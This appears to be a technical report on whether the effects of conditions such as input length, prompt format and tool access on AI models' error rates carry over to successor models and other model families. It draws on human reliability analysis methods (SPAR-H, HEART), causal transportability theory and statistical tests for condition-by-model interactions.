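# Stability of condition effects on AI error rates across model versions and model families

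## Condition effects, model updates and three meanings of stability

An AI model's error rate, the share of tasks on which its output is wrong, depends on the conditions in which the model works. A language model that answers questions about a clause in a two-page contract almost perfectly may make more mistakes when the same clause appears in a two-hundred-page bundle. Changing the prompt layout or removing a search tool can also change the error rate. Risk analysts need figures for these effects because people seldom use a system in the controlled conditions in which it was tested. But developers replace their models every few months, and a figure measured on one model may not apply to the next.

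Suppose an analyst tests a model with questions about documents and finds errors on 2% of the short documents and 6% of the long ones. Document length is the *condition*, a feature of the input or working environment that can vary while the task stays the same. The 2% is the *baseline error rate*, the rise from 2% to 6% is the *condition effect*, and 6 divided by 2 gives a *multiplier* of 3. The developer then replaces the model with a *successor*, and a quick test on short documents finds a baseline error rate of 1%. The analyst can either estimate 3% for long documents, assuming the multiplier is still 3, or repeat the long-document test. Using the old multiplier without measuring it again is called *transporting* it, and this is safe only if document length multiplies both models' error rates by the same factor.

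Something like this happened with GLM, a model family from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with public weights on synthetic documents, which a program had filled in from a database so that every correct answer was known in advance. Some questions asked for information the documents did not contain, and answering one of these counted as a fabrication. GLM 4.5 fabricated 1.19% of the time when the documents filled 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 3.19% at 128,000, a multiplier of 2.7. For GLM 4.6 the rates were 7.04% and 13.75%, a multiplier of 2.0. For GLM 4.7 they were 16.27% and 10.42%, a multiplier of 0.64, so longer input went with fewer fabrications. An analyst who applied GLM 4.5's multiplier to the later versions' 32,000-token rates would have predicted about 19% for GLM 4.6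 and 44% for GLM 4.7 at 128,000 tokens.

These multipliers are less precise than their decimals suggest. For each model and length, Roig reports the lowest rate at any temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is) and on any hardware, so the rates being compared may come from different temperatures or hardware. When the baseline is very small, a slight change in it also changes the multiplier noticeably. At temperature zero, GLM 4.5 fabricated 1.59% of the time on Nvidia servers and 1.88% on AMD servers; with 1.88% as the baseline, its multiplier is 1.7. The reversal in GLM 4.7 holds despite these problems, since Roig found a similar drop, from 17.56% to 10.49%, at the settings that gave the best overall accuracy.

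### A formula from human reliability analysis

The calculation behind the example is one line long:

error rate under a condition = baseline error rate × multiplier

When several conditions apply at once, the analyst multiplies by each condition's multiplier. Specialists in human reliability analysis, who estimate the probability that an operator in, say, a nuclear control room will make an error, have long worked this way. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) write in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that these methods generally start from a standard value and modify it with a set of context factors. These factors are commonly called *performance-shaping factors*, which Boring and Blackman (2007) define in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* as aspects of the person, the environment, the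 organisation or the task that specifically worsen or improve human performance.

The SPAR-H method starts from a baseline of one error in 100 for diagnosis and one in 1,000 for an action such as throwing a switch. Eight factors raise or lower these rates: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the ergonomics of the controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. High stress doubles the probability of error. Poor procedures multiply it by 5, and missing procedures by 50. A diagnosis under high stress with poor procedures therefore has an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 5, or one in ten. The multipliers come partly from older handbooks and partly from expert judgement.

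An analyst modelling an AI component has good reason to copy this approach. Probabilistic risk assessment, the wider discipline, calculates the chance that a plant or an aircraft fails from the failure rates of its parts, so when one of the parts is a language model, the analyst needs a failure rate for it too. Early methods for human error made the analyst find a stock scenario that resembled the job at hand. According to Boring and Blackman, performance-shaping factors made the analysis easier to generalise. A list of multipliers for AI models would offer the same convenience, because the analyst could measure the baseline error rate on short tasks that need little compute and look up the effects of other conditions. Testing those conditions directly takes a lot of compute. Roig's tests, at up to three input lengths and four temperatures per model, used 172 billion tokens.

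In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) translate human performance-shaping factors one by one into equivalents for the software that drives a car. Fatigue becomes degraded sensors or exhausted computing capacity, and experience becomes the maturity of the system, which depends on its exposure to data and its test results. They treat over-the-air software updates as a major consideration because new software may not suit the hardware already in the car.

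Skogstad and colleagues think new context factors made for AI would be ideal, but they warn that any analysis of a system that keeps learning is "quickly outdated". Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have a similar worry about risk assessment as a whole. They write that the decision procedures of modern AI are "often in flux" as developers retrain models and issue new releases, and that the usual arithmetic of component failure rates is not enough.

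Even for people, Boring and Blackman concede that the formula's factors may not act independently and that their effects may not multiply. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, still calculates human error from such factors in its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, but has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how they enter the calculation. With AI models, the formula can predict error rates above 100%. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 fabricated 69.53% of the time, 9.9 times its rate at 32,000. Multiplying GLM 4.7's baseline of 16.27% by 9.9 gives a predicted rate of 161%, but the observed rate was 46.73%.

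### What an update can change

What users call "the model" has several parts, and a developer can change any of them. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. A developer can train new weights from scratch, or keep most of the old model and repeat only the post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, call tools and answer in a certain style. The chat template is the fixed markup that joins the instructions, the user's message and any tool results into the single text that the model processes. If a prompt format causes more errors only because it conflicts with the template, a new template can remove the effect.

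Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting whose default can change controls how much. OpenAI's *Changelog* for April 24, 2026 lists medium effort as the new default with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes to the default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent: from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and back to high on April 7, after users had complained. An analyst who leaves the setting alone may therefore vary a condition without noticing.

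Serving software, which loads a model's weights and runs them on chips, can change while the weights stay the same. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster this way. On March 13 it fixed the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, kept the model's name, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. Different serving software may have affected error rates considerably in one case Roig found, though a speedup alone would be expected to change them little. At 32,000 tokens and temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of the time on Nvidia servers and 14.38% on AMD servers, which ran a build of the serving program vLLM about two months older. At 128,000 tokens, the rate on the AMD servers was 7.71%. Greater length therefore seems to roughly halve fabrication (a multiplier of 0.54) if the short-document baseline comes from the AMD servers, but to raise it by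 a fifth if the baseline comes from the Nvidia servers. Roig suspects that the software version explains the discrepancy but has not proved it.

The outermost layer is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. Two further changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 were changes to the harness. From March 26, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for over an hour. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Later tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, so this small condition effect carried over from one version to the next. Neither change affected the API that other firms use to reach the same models. Anthropic also tunes the harness to each new model before release, so a customer who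 compares the product before and after a launch cannot attribute a shift in a multiplier to the model alone.

How much of the stack changes depends on the kind of replacement. A new snapshot is a later copy of a model under the same name. OpenAI's label `chat-latest` points to a current ChatGPT model, and OpenAI updated it on June 24 and August 6, 2026. Users can't always identify the snapshot from the name. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the default snapshot as `gpt-6-astra`, with no date. A new generation, such as GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.5, can change weights, defaults and features at once. A generation can also include models of different sizes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna, and a customer may well move from Sol to Luna to save money. If the customer changes vendors, the two stacks may have nothing in common.

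Roig's figures are a reason not to assume that multipliers differ least between snapshots and most between vendors. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplied fabrication by 1.16 in the model with 405 billion parameters (weights), by 1.14 in the one with 70 billion and by 0.80 in the one with 8 billion. DeepSeek V3.1, from a different vendor, had the same multiplier as the largest Llama, 1.16.

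The analyst also cannot keep using the old model indefinitely. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and it lists December 11, 2026 as the last day of `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, sixteen months after the date in the model's name. By contrast, Skogstad and colleagues note that analysts of human error still use numbers from a 1983 handbook. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for this model and for GPT-4, o1 and o3. An analyst who had measured a length multiplier on each of those four models would now have four candidate values for one successor, and OpenAI has since added GPT-6.1 Sol.

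### Stability of sign, ranking and size

Calling a condition effect stable can mean three things. *Stability of sign* means that the multiplier stays on the same side of 1, so a condition that hurt the old model also hurts the new one, and a condition that helped still helps. *Stability of ranking* means that the conditions keep their order of severity. *Stability of size* means that each multiplier keeps its value, within a margin the analyst can tolerate. In the invented figures below, for a model A and its successor B, only the sign is stable.

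| Condition | Model A: error rate | Model A: multiplier | Model B: error rate | Model B: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Long input | 6.0% | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| No search tool | 4.0% | 2.0 | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Unusual prompt format | 3.0% | 1.5 | 1.2% | 1.2 |

All three conditions raise error rates for both models, but long input raises them most for A and losing the search tool raises them most for B. A's multipliers would predict an error rate of 3% for B on long input, twice the true rate, and 2% without the tool, half the true rate. A team that relied on them would spend money on splitting up long documents instead of guarding against tool outages, which are the bigger problem for B. The error rate without the tool is 4% for both models, so the multiplier doubled only because the baseline halved.

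If the sizes of the effects are stable, their ranking and signs are too, but signs can change even when the ranking is stable. For example, multipliers of 3, 2 and 1.5 on the error rate could shrink to 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8. Their order would be the same, but the mildest condition would have gone from raising the error rate to lowering it. The sign can also depend on how strong the condition is. GLM 4.7 fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but 2.9 times as much at 200,000.

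How much the size of a condition effect can drift before it matters depends on how the estimate is used. For novel or rare AI failures, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and a multiplier can often fall from 3 to 2 without moving the estimate into a different band. The same drop matters to an operator who must keep errors below 5% and has a baseline of 2%, because a multiplier of 3 gives an error rate of 6% and a multiplier of 2 gives 4%.

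Announcements of a better model are mostly about its baseline error rate, which can change while the multipliers stay the same. Between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, the lowest fabrication rate that Roig found at 32,000 tokens fell from 26.49% to 6.35%, but the multiplier for 128,000 tokens barely changed, from 1.15 to 1.16. The same effect fell from 4.0 to 1.0 percentage points, so whether it shrank depends on the scale used. The multiplier did change between two models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. M2 and M2.1 had similar baselines, 6.55% and 5.06%, but the multiplier rose from 1.1 to 1.9. As a result, M2.1 had a lower fabrication rate than M2 at 32,000 tokens but a higher one at 128,000, 9.72% compared with 7.22%.

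A single accuracy score does not show this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a related criticism of current evaluations, that one metric does not measure whether an agent withstands perturbations. Even models with the same baseline error rate can respond very differently to a change in conditions. GLM 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Next both fabricated 7.04% of the time at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens the rate was 10.25% for Qwen3 Next and nearly 70% for GLM 4.6.

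## Theory: when an effect measured on one model should hold for another

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next fabricated at the same rate on short documents but at very different rates on long ones, so a model's response to length must depend on something other than its baseline rate. Epidemiologists call such a feature an *effect modifier*. Age is a common one. If a drug helps young patients more than old ones, a trial in a city with a young population will overstate the drug's benefit in a city with an older population, unless researchers adjust for age.

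Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give this correction a formal theory, which they call *transportability*. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can reweight the trial results:

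outcome rate in New York = sum over ages of (outcome rate at that age in the Los Angeles trial × share of New Yorkers of that age)

With a language model, tasks take the place of residents and the type of task takes the place of age. Suppose a model gets 4% of lookup questions wrong and 12% of multi-step questions wrong when documents are long. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 8%, but a customer whose questions are 80% lookups should expect 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%. The same calculation for short documents gives the customer's baseline, and dividing 5.6% by that baseline gives the multiplier. This works without a new test as long as the model stays the same.

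When the model changes, the 4% and the 12% may change too. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such possible differences with a *selection diagram*, which shows causes and effects and marks every mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Some marked differences don't alter the condition effect. For example, if customers send long documents to the successor more often than they did to the old model, length still has the same effect on any one question. New weights are a harder case because training can alter the step from input to answer, which produces the condition effect. If that step is marked, the old experiment does not justify any estimate for the new model without further assumptions.

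Pearl and Bareinboim describe this as a worst-case analysis, since it treats every variable as a possible modifier. An analyst can draw stronger conclusions by making more assumptions. For instance, long documents might cause errors mainly because the model misses the relevant passage. If the old model misses the passage in 10% of long documents, and is wrong 2% of the time when it finds the passage and 60% of the time when it doesn't, its error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%. If the successor misses the passage in only 3% of long documents, its estimated error rate is 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 60%, or about 3.7%. This estimate is valid only if the 2% and 60% rates still hold for the successor. Pearl and Bareinboim derive the same kind of reweighting for a biological marker that lies between a treatment and a disease.

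### Modifiers an outsider can observe

Another possible assumption is that a condition effect depends on a few features of the model, such as its size or how much it reasons, so models with the same features respond alike. To use this assumption, an analyst has to know those features. Anyone can look up a closed model's name, price, input limit and reasoning setting. But developers routinely keep proprietary models' parameter counts secret, and they often don't disclose the training data mix even for models with public weights, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. *AI Cartography* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmark results, includes each model's size, architecture, generation, chat template and numerical precision, but not its training data, which may well matter most for condition effects.

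A measured feature can also be a poor proxy for an unmeasured one. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine the Los Angeles researchers recording language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers acquire language earlier, people with the same score differ in age between the two cities, and reweighting by score gives the wrong answer. Adjusting for a model's price or baseline error rate could fail in the same way, because two models with the same baseline can have different training and respond differently to long input.

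Reweighting also requires what Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, call overlap: the study must include every kind of individual in the target population. A trial with no patients over 70 can't be reweighted to a population that includes them. Each model has only one size and one architecture, so testing one large model gives no results for small ones. Testing several models helps, but few models are well documented, and they differ in many ways. According to König and colleagues, the data mix alone can have thousands of components. They also warn that the average effect across model families may not be the effect in any particular family. They study changes to training, such as adding mathematics data, rather than changes to prompts, but they cite work in which the better choice of training data changed when other training settings did.

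Few language model researchers use this theory so far. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies it to the question of whether a steering vector (an adjustment to a model's internal activity) that makes GPT-4 more honest would also work on other models. The paper adds that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools for answering this. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists, recommends limiting many causal claims to the exact wording tested. It also says that findings need testing across model families and versions, among other things.

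### The same change on four scales

A successor usually has a different baseline, so the analyst also has to decide what it means for an effect to stay the same. Suppose a condition raises one model's error rate from 2% to 20%, a multiplier of 10. Applying the same multiplier to a model with a baseline of 20% gives an error rate of 200%, which is impossible, like the earlier prediction for GLM 4.7. The same problem arises in medicine. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, points out that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for reviewing medical evidence, instructs clinicians to combine a patient's baseline risk with a relative risk, although this calculation can give a risk above 100%.

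There are other ways to describe the change from 2% to 20%. The difference is 18 percentage points. The odds of an error, which are the errors divided by the correct answers, rise from 2/98 to 20/80, and dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 12.25. The success rate falls from 98% to 80%, a ratio of 0.816. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, list the formula by which each measure turns a new baseline into a prediction:

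| Measure assumed constant | Value | Prediction at a 1% baseline | Prediction at a 20% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of error rates (multiplier) | 10 | 10% | 200% |
| Odds ratio | 12.25 | 11% | 75% |
| Difference | +18 points | 19% | 38% |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.816 | 19% | 35% |

At a 1% baseline, the multiplier and the odds ratio give nearly the same prediction, because they are almost equal when errors are rare. The difference and the ratio of success rates also agree with each other, but they give an error rate almost twice as high. At a 20% baseline, all four predictions differ, and one of them is impossible.

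A multiplier and a difference can't both stay constant when the baseline changes, unless the condition has no effect. If the multiplier is *m* at baselines *p* and *q*, the differences are (*m* − 1)*p* and (*m* − 1)*q*, which are equal only if *m* = 1 or *p* = *q*. This is why the multiplier for DeepSeek V3 could stay the same after the update to V3.1 while the difference shrank. A constant multiplier rules out a constant odds ratio for similar reasons. The difference and the odds ratio can both stay constant, but only when the two changes mirror each other around 50%. For example, going from 20% to 40% and going from 60% to 80% are both rises of 20 points with an odds ratio of 2.67.

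Which measure stays constant, if any does, depends on how the condition causes errors. In one set of medical data that Colnet and colleagues use, blood-pressure drugs multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and in patients with a baseline risk of 20%. The risk therefore fell by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. They also describe an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, in which the multiplier for the risk of death changes with the players' health. Playing kills one in six of those who would otherwise have lived, so the survival rate falls to five sixths of its baseline in any group, while the ratio of death rates is enormous in a healthy group and small in a sick one.

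In 1958, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps recommended comparing death rates when a treatment reduces risk and survival rates when it increases risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that the survival ratio for a harmful treatment will be stable if the treatment never saves anyone and if susceptibility to it is unrelated to baseline risk and equally common in both groups.

Long input could do the same harm to two models and still multiply their error rates by different amounts. Suppose it makes a model overlook the key clause in 10% of documents, however hard the question is. A model with a baseline error rate of 2% then has an error rate of 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 11.8% on long documents, or 5.9 times its baseline. For a successor with a 1% baseline, the rate is 10.9%, or 10.9 times its baseline.

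The multiplier works better when a condition gives the same weakness more chances to cause an error. If a task grows from one step to ten, and each step fails independently with probability *p*, the error rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. This gives 9.6% when *p* is 1% and 18.3% when *p* is 2%, so the multiplier is a little under 10 for both. When *p* is 20%, the error rate is 89% and the multiplier is only 4.5.

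An overall multiplier can also change even when the multiplier for every type of question stays the same. For example, on a test with equal numbers of lookup and multi-step questions, long input might multiply errors by 5 for lookups and by 1.5 for multi-step questions. If both baseline error rates are 2%, the rates on long documents are 10% and 3%, and the overall multiplier is 6.5 / 2 = 3.25. If a successor model cuts the lookup baseline to 0.5% and the multi-step baseline stays at 2%, the rates on long documents are 2.5% and 3%, and the overall multiplier is 2.75 / 1.25 = 2.2. It falls because lookups, which have the larger multiplier, now produce a smaller share of the baseline errors.

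Odds ratios are worse in this respect. Colnet and colleagues give a made-up drug trial in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 for both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* shows that even the ranking of two treatments by their overall odds ratios can switch when the baseline risk changes. The difference is simpler to average, but adding it to a new baseline can give an impossible rate, such as 108% when 18 points are added to 90%.

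The multiplier is undefined if the model makes no errors under the reference condition. Suppose it gets none of 200 short questions wrong and 6 of 200 long ones. The difference is 3 percentage points, but the multiplier is 6 divided by 0. The true baseline error rate is probably not exactly zero, and could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At 1.5% the multiplier would be 2, but at a far lower rate it would be far higher. A common fix is to add half an error to each count, which gives a multiplier of 13, but adding a whole error gives 7. Analysts will face this problem more often as models become more reliable on short, easy tasks.

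The size of an effect can be stable across models on one scale and unstable on another, but its sign and the ranking of conditions within a model do not depend on the scale. If a condition raises a model's error rate, the multiplier and the odds ratio are above 1 and the difference is above 0, so a change of sign shows up on every scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another. All conditions for a single model share one baseline, so every measure ranks them in the same order of severity.

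### Reasons to expect change and reasons to expect persistence

A published effect may shrink on newer models because developers can read about it and train against it. Once a paper shows that models make more mistakes when, for example, the answer options change order, a developer can generate thousands of reordered questions and train on them. König and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the data for newer models is increasingly tuned to benchmark tasks. Those studies concern benchmark scores in general, so it is an inference that this tuning also shrinks condition effects. If it does, the best-documented effects are the least safe to assume for a new model. Published effects may also shrink on a new model because researchers are more likely to publish large effects, and some of those were large partly by luck.

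Training on a benchmark can also make a multiplier larger. If the training data contains only the standard prompt format, the baseline error rate might fall from 4% to 1% while the error rate in an unusual format falls only from 8% to 6%. The multiplier would rise from 2 to 6, even though the new model makes fewer errors in both formats.

The move to reasoning by default is another reason to expect effects to change. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate a badly laid-out question or go back to a passage it missed, so an effect measured on direct answers may disappear. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) advises treating the switch from direct answers to written reasoning as a separate design factor, because it can change how a program extracts the answers and possibly what the test measures.

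Architectures and chat templates differ most between vendors, so a small model from the same family should be a better guide to a large one than a competitor's model is. König and colleagues offer some support for this by analogy. They report that DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from trial models that used a thousandth of the compute, and several groups have found that such predictions hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same. In Roig's results for Llama 3.1, however, the sign of the length effect differed between sizes, so even a model from the same family can be an unreliable guide.

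An effect may hold across models partly because most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each token gives to the others. In a longer input, that weight is spread over more tokens, whoever trained the model, although some newer models replace part of the attention with mechanisms that need less computation. Developers also train on much of the same public text, so a layout that is rare on the web is likely to be unfamiliar to many models.

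Some limits come from the task. Without a search tool, no model can reliably give this morning's share price, however well it is trained. The error rate under such a condition stays close to 100% across models, but the multiplier can differ.

*AMEL* (2026), which studied how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's later judgements, offers some direct evidence that an effect can persist across models. The pattern was consistent in 12 models from five providers. Differences between models accounted for only 2.6% of the variance, and differences between the items they judged for 6.6%. However, the statistical analysis assumed that the message history affected all 12 models equally and let only their average levels differ, so the 2.6% doesn't show that the effect was equal.

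### Distinguishing change from sampling noise

Conditions can rank differently on two models even when their true error rates are the same on both. Suppose three conditions have true error rates of 6%, 5% and 4%, and an analyst tests each on 300 questions. Chance typically moves each measured rate by about a percentage point, so the measured rates fall in the correct order only about 45% of the time. If the analyst tests a second model with the same true rates, the two rankings will differ in about seven cases out of ten. With 3,000 questions per condition, each model's measured rates fall in the correct order about 92% of the time.

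Rankings of models are just as unstable. *TraceDance* (2026) compares nine models on 107 benchmarks of agent behaviour and recomputes their ranking on 5,000 random resamples of the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples, but the ranks of the next four models overlapped. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares pairs of models on how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and tests whether the better model on this measure stays ahead after adjusting for differences in accuracy. The order reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons, but only 122 of those reversals persisted in at least 95% of resamples.

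One remedy is to give each rank an interval. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does this for models by comparing them in pairs and counting how many are significantly better or worse than a given one, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The same method would work for conditions. Without the correction, an analyst who checks 20 unchanged conditions at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm.

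To find out whether a particular effect has changed, an analyst can run a *condition-by-model interaction test*. The usual version is a regression that predicts errors from the model, the condition and an extra term for the combination of the two. If the condition has the same effect on both models, the extra term is zero. With two models and one condition, a pocket calculator is enough. In this invented example, each model answers 500 short and 500 long questions:

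| | Errors, short | Errors, long | Multiplier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 (2.0%) | 30 (6.0%) | 3.0 | 4.0 points |
| Successor | 5 (1.0%) | 8 (1.6%) | 1.6 | 0.6 points |

The multiplier seems to have nearly halved, from 3.0 to 1.6. To test this, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of old to new, ln(3.0/1.6) = 0.63. The standard error of that logarithm is roughly the square root of the sum of one over each error count, √(1/10 + 1/30 + 1/5 + 1/8) = 0.68. The 95% confidence interval is 0.63 ± 1.96 × 0.68, so the old multiplier could be anywhere from half to seven times the new one, a range that includes no change. With ten times as many questions and the same error rates, the interval for the ratio would be 1.2 to 2.9, and the analyst could conclude that the multiplier had fallen.

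Whether the effect changed significantly also depends on the scale. On the original 500 questions, the difference fell by 3.4 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 6.2), a significant change, while the multiplier did not change significantly. An analyst should choose the scale before looking at the results, and it should be the scale on which the estimate will be applied to another model.

These calculations treat the four sets of answers as independent. It is better to use the same questions for both models and both conditions and analyse the paired results, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends, because pairing removes the variation due to question difficulty. A *mixed model*, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty, can be used for this analysis. NIST, the US standards institute, tried mixed models on 22 leading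 language models and three benchmarks and found that they quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

*Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) looks for prompts that improve product recommendations across language models, but its regression leaves out the interaction between prompt and model. It allows some models to be more accurate than others but assumes that each prompt has the same effect on all of them, so it can identify prompts that help on average but can't show whether one of them hurts a particular model. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares people and language models on conditional sentences, includes an interaction between prompt type and respondent. Adding this term improved the fit statistic by 763, where any improvement above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

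A condition can have little effect on average and still have large effects on individual models. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three language models acted as judges, using several wordings of the instructions. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the result, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. Changing the wording affected the judges differently, and the effects largely cancelled out on average. Adding test items doesn't reduce this error, which depends on how many wordings and judges the analyst samples.

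Consistent results from repeating the same test are evidence only about that prompt and that model, because any interaction between the two recurs in every run (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). Repeated runs are still useful for measuring random variation. The share of variance that *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes to prompts is an upper bound because it may include some run-to-run noise.

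A non-significant interaction is also weak evidence of stability, as the 500-question example shows. To claim that a multiplier has stayed the same, an analyst has to set a margin and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. A margin of 1.5 times in either direction requires about 94 errors in each of the four cells, even if the two measured multipliers are identical. At a baseline error rate of 1%, that is about 9,400 short questions for each model.

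## Reviews and simulator studies of human error multipliers

Studies of human error rarely collect 94 errors in each cell. Analysts still reuse human multipliers for decades and across industries, assuming that people respond to stress, lost sleep or a confusing display much as they did when the multipliers were first published. If they do, human multipliers are a precedent for successful transfer, and AI models are a harder case. But a multiplier can remain in a handbook without anyone having checked that it still holds for people.

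### Thirty years of evidence on HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, dates from 1985, and analysts have used it in rail, healthcare, aviation and nuclear power. The analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with its own baseline error rate, and multiplies that rate by a factor for each condition that applies, from a list of 38. The multipliers range from 17, for someone unfamiliar with the task, down to 1.02. Each is a maximum, which the analyst scales down when a condition is only partly present. Time pressure has a multiplier of 11, so if the analyst judges it to be 40% present, the error rate rises by a factor of (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5.

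Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked these multipliers against later research. The review was not independent, because Williams created HEART and his company funded the work jointly with the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources and found 180 papers that had at least ten people in each condition, used participants who resembled the working population, and counted errors rather than measuring reaction times. This is fewer than five papers per multiplier on average, and about 15 of the 180 concerned age alone.

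Bell and Williams kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, but not all 32 have passed a test. They kept a multiplier if new studies supported it or if no new study challenged it, and they don't say how many they kept for each reason. They kept the one for a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, although nobody has studied that condition systematically, and the one for lack of exercise, although they don't know whether it affects reliability at all.

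They revised the other six:

| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 | A few studies, one with a factor of 2.2 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | A few studies, with factors from 1.02 to 2.2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 | Studies including one on cold, with factors of 1.4 and 1.9 |
| Lost sleep, per 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.2 | Many studies |
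| Unneeded extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 | One study, with a factor of 1.29 |
| Age, per ten years | 1.02 | 1.16 | About 15 papers |

All six multipliers went up. The old multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures meant 20% more errors, and the new one means 200% more. The old figure was probably a poor estimate, since people are unlikely to have become ten times as sensitive to inconsistency in thirty years. The new one may be poor too, because Bell and Williams found very few relevant studies and ask for more. Their only new evidence on extra team members is a study of driving tests, which candidates were 1.29 times as likely to fail when another person was present.

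They also added two conditions to the original list. Distraction multiplies errors by up to 4, and working at the worst time of day, around 3 a.m., multiplies them by 2.4 compared with the best time, around 4 p.m.

Bell and Williams consider the existence, direction and ranking of the effects stable, but not their size. A stable ranking is plausible for conditions whose multipliers are far apart, such as time pressure (about 11) and boredom (about 1.4). However, Bell and Williams's own revisions changed the order among the milder conditions. The multiplier for emotional stress rose from 1.3 to 2, while the one for inconsistent displays rose from 1.2 to 3, so emotional stress now ranks lower.

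### Multipliers copied from older tables

Boring and Blackman reconstructed how the developers of SPAR-H chose its multipliers. The developers took most of them from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a 1983 handbook. For each level of a factor, they found the THERP entry that matched best and divided its error probability by SPAR-H's baseline. For example, THERP gives an error probability of 0.005 for responding to six alarms at once, and SPAR-H's baseline for actions is 0.001, so a highly complex task has a multiplier of 5.

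Where THERP had no suitable entry, the developers used their judgement. In the first edition, from 1995, they gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10 because they thought it resembled poor training or missing procedures. The 2005 edition uses 2 for diagnosis and 5 for actions. Most multipliers below 1, which are for conditions that reduce errors, also came from judgement because THERP did not cover such conditions.

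All three editions of SPAR-H use baselines of 0.01 and 0.001, and the multipliers for high and extreme stress are the same in 1995 and 2005. The developers carried numbers over or rematched them to old tables without taking new measurements of operators, so neither an unchanged number nor a changed one is evidence of whether people changed. For example, the multiplier for missing procedures rose from 10 to 50 between 1995 and 2005, but the 2005 value rests on a THERP entry that was already in use in 1995. That entry, an error probability of 0.05, supported a multiplier of 5 for poor procedures in diagnosis in 1995 (0.05 / 0.01) and a multiplier of 50 for missing procedures in actions in 2005 (0.05 / 0.001).

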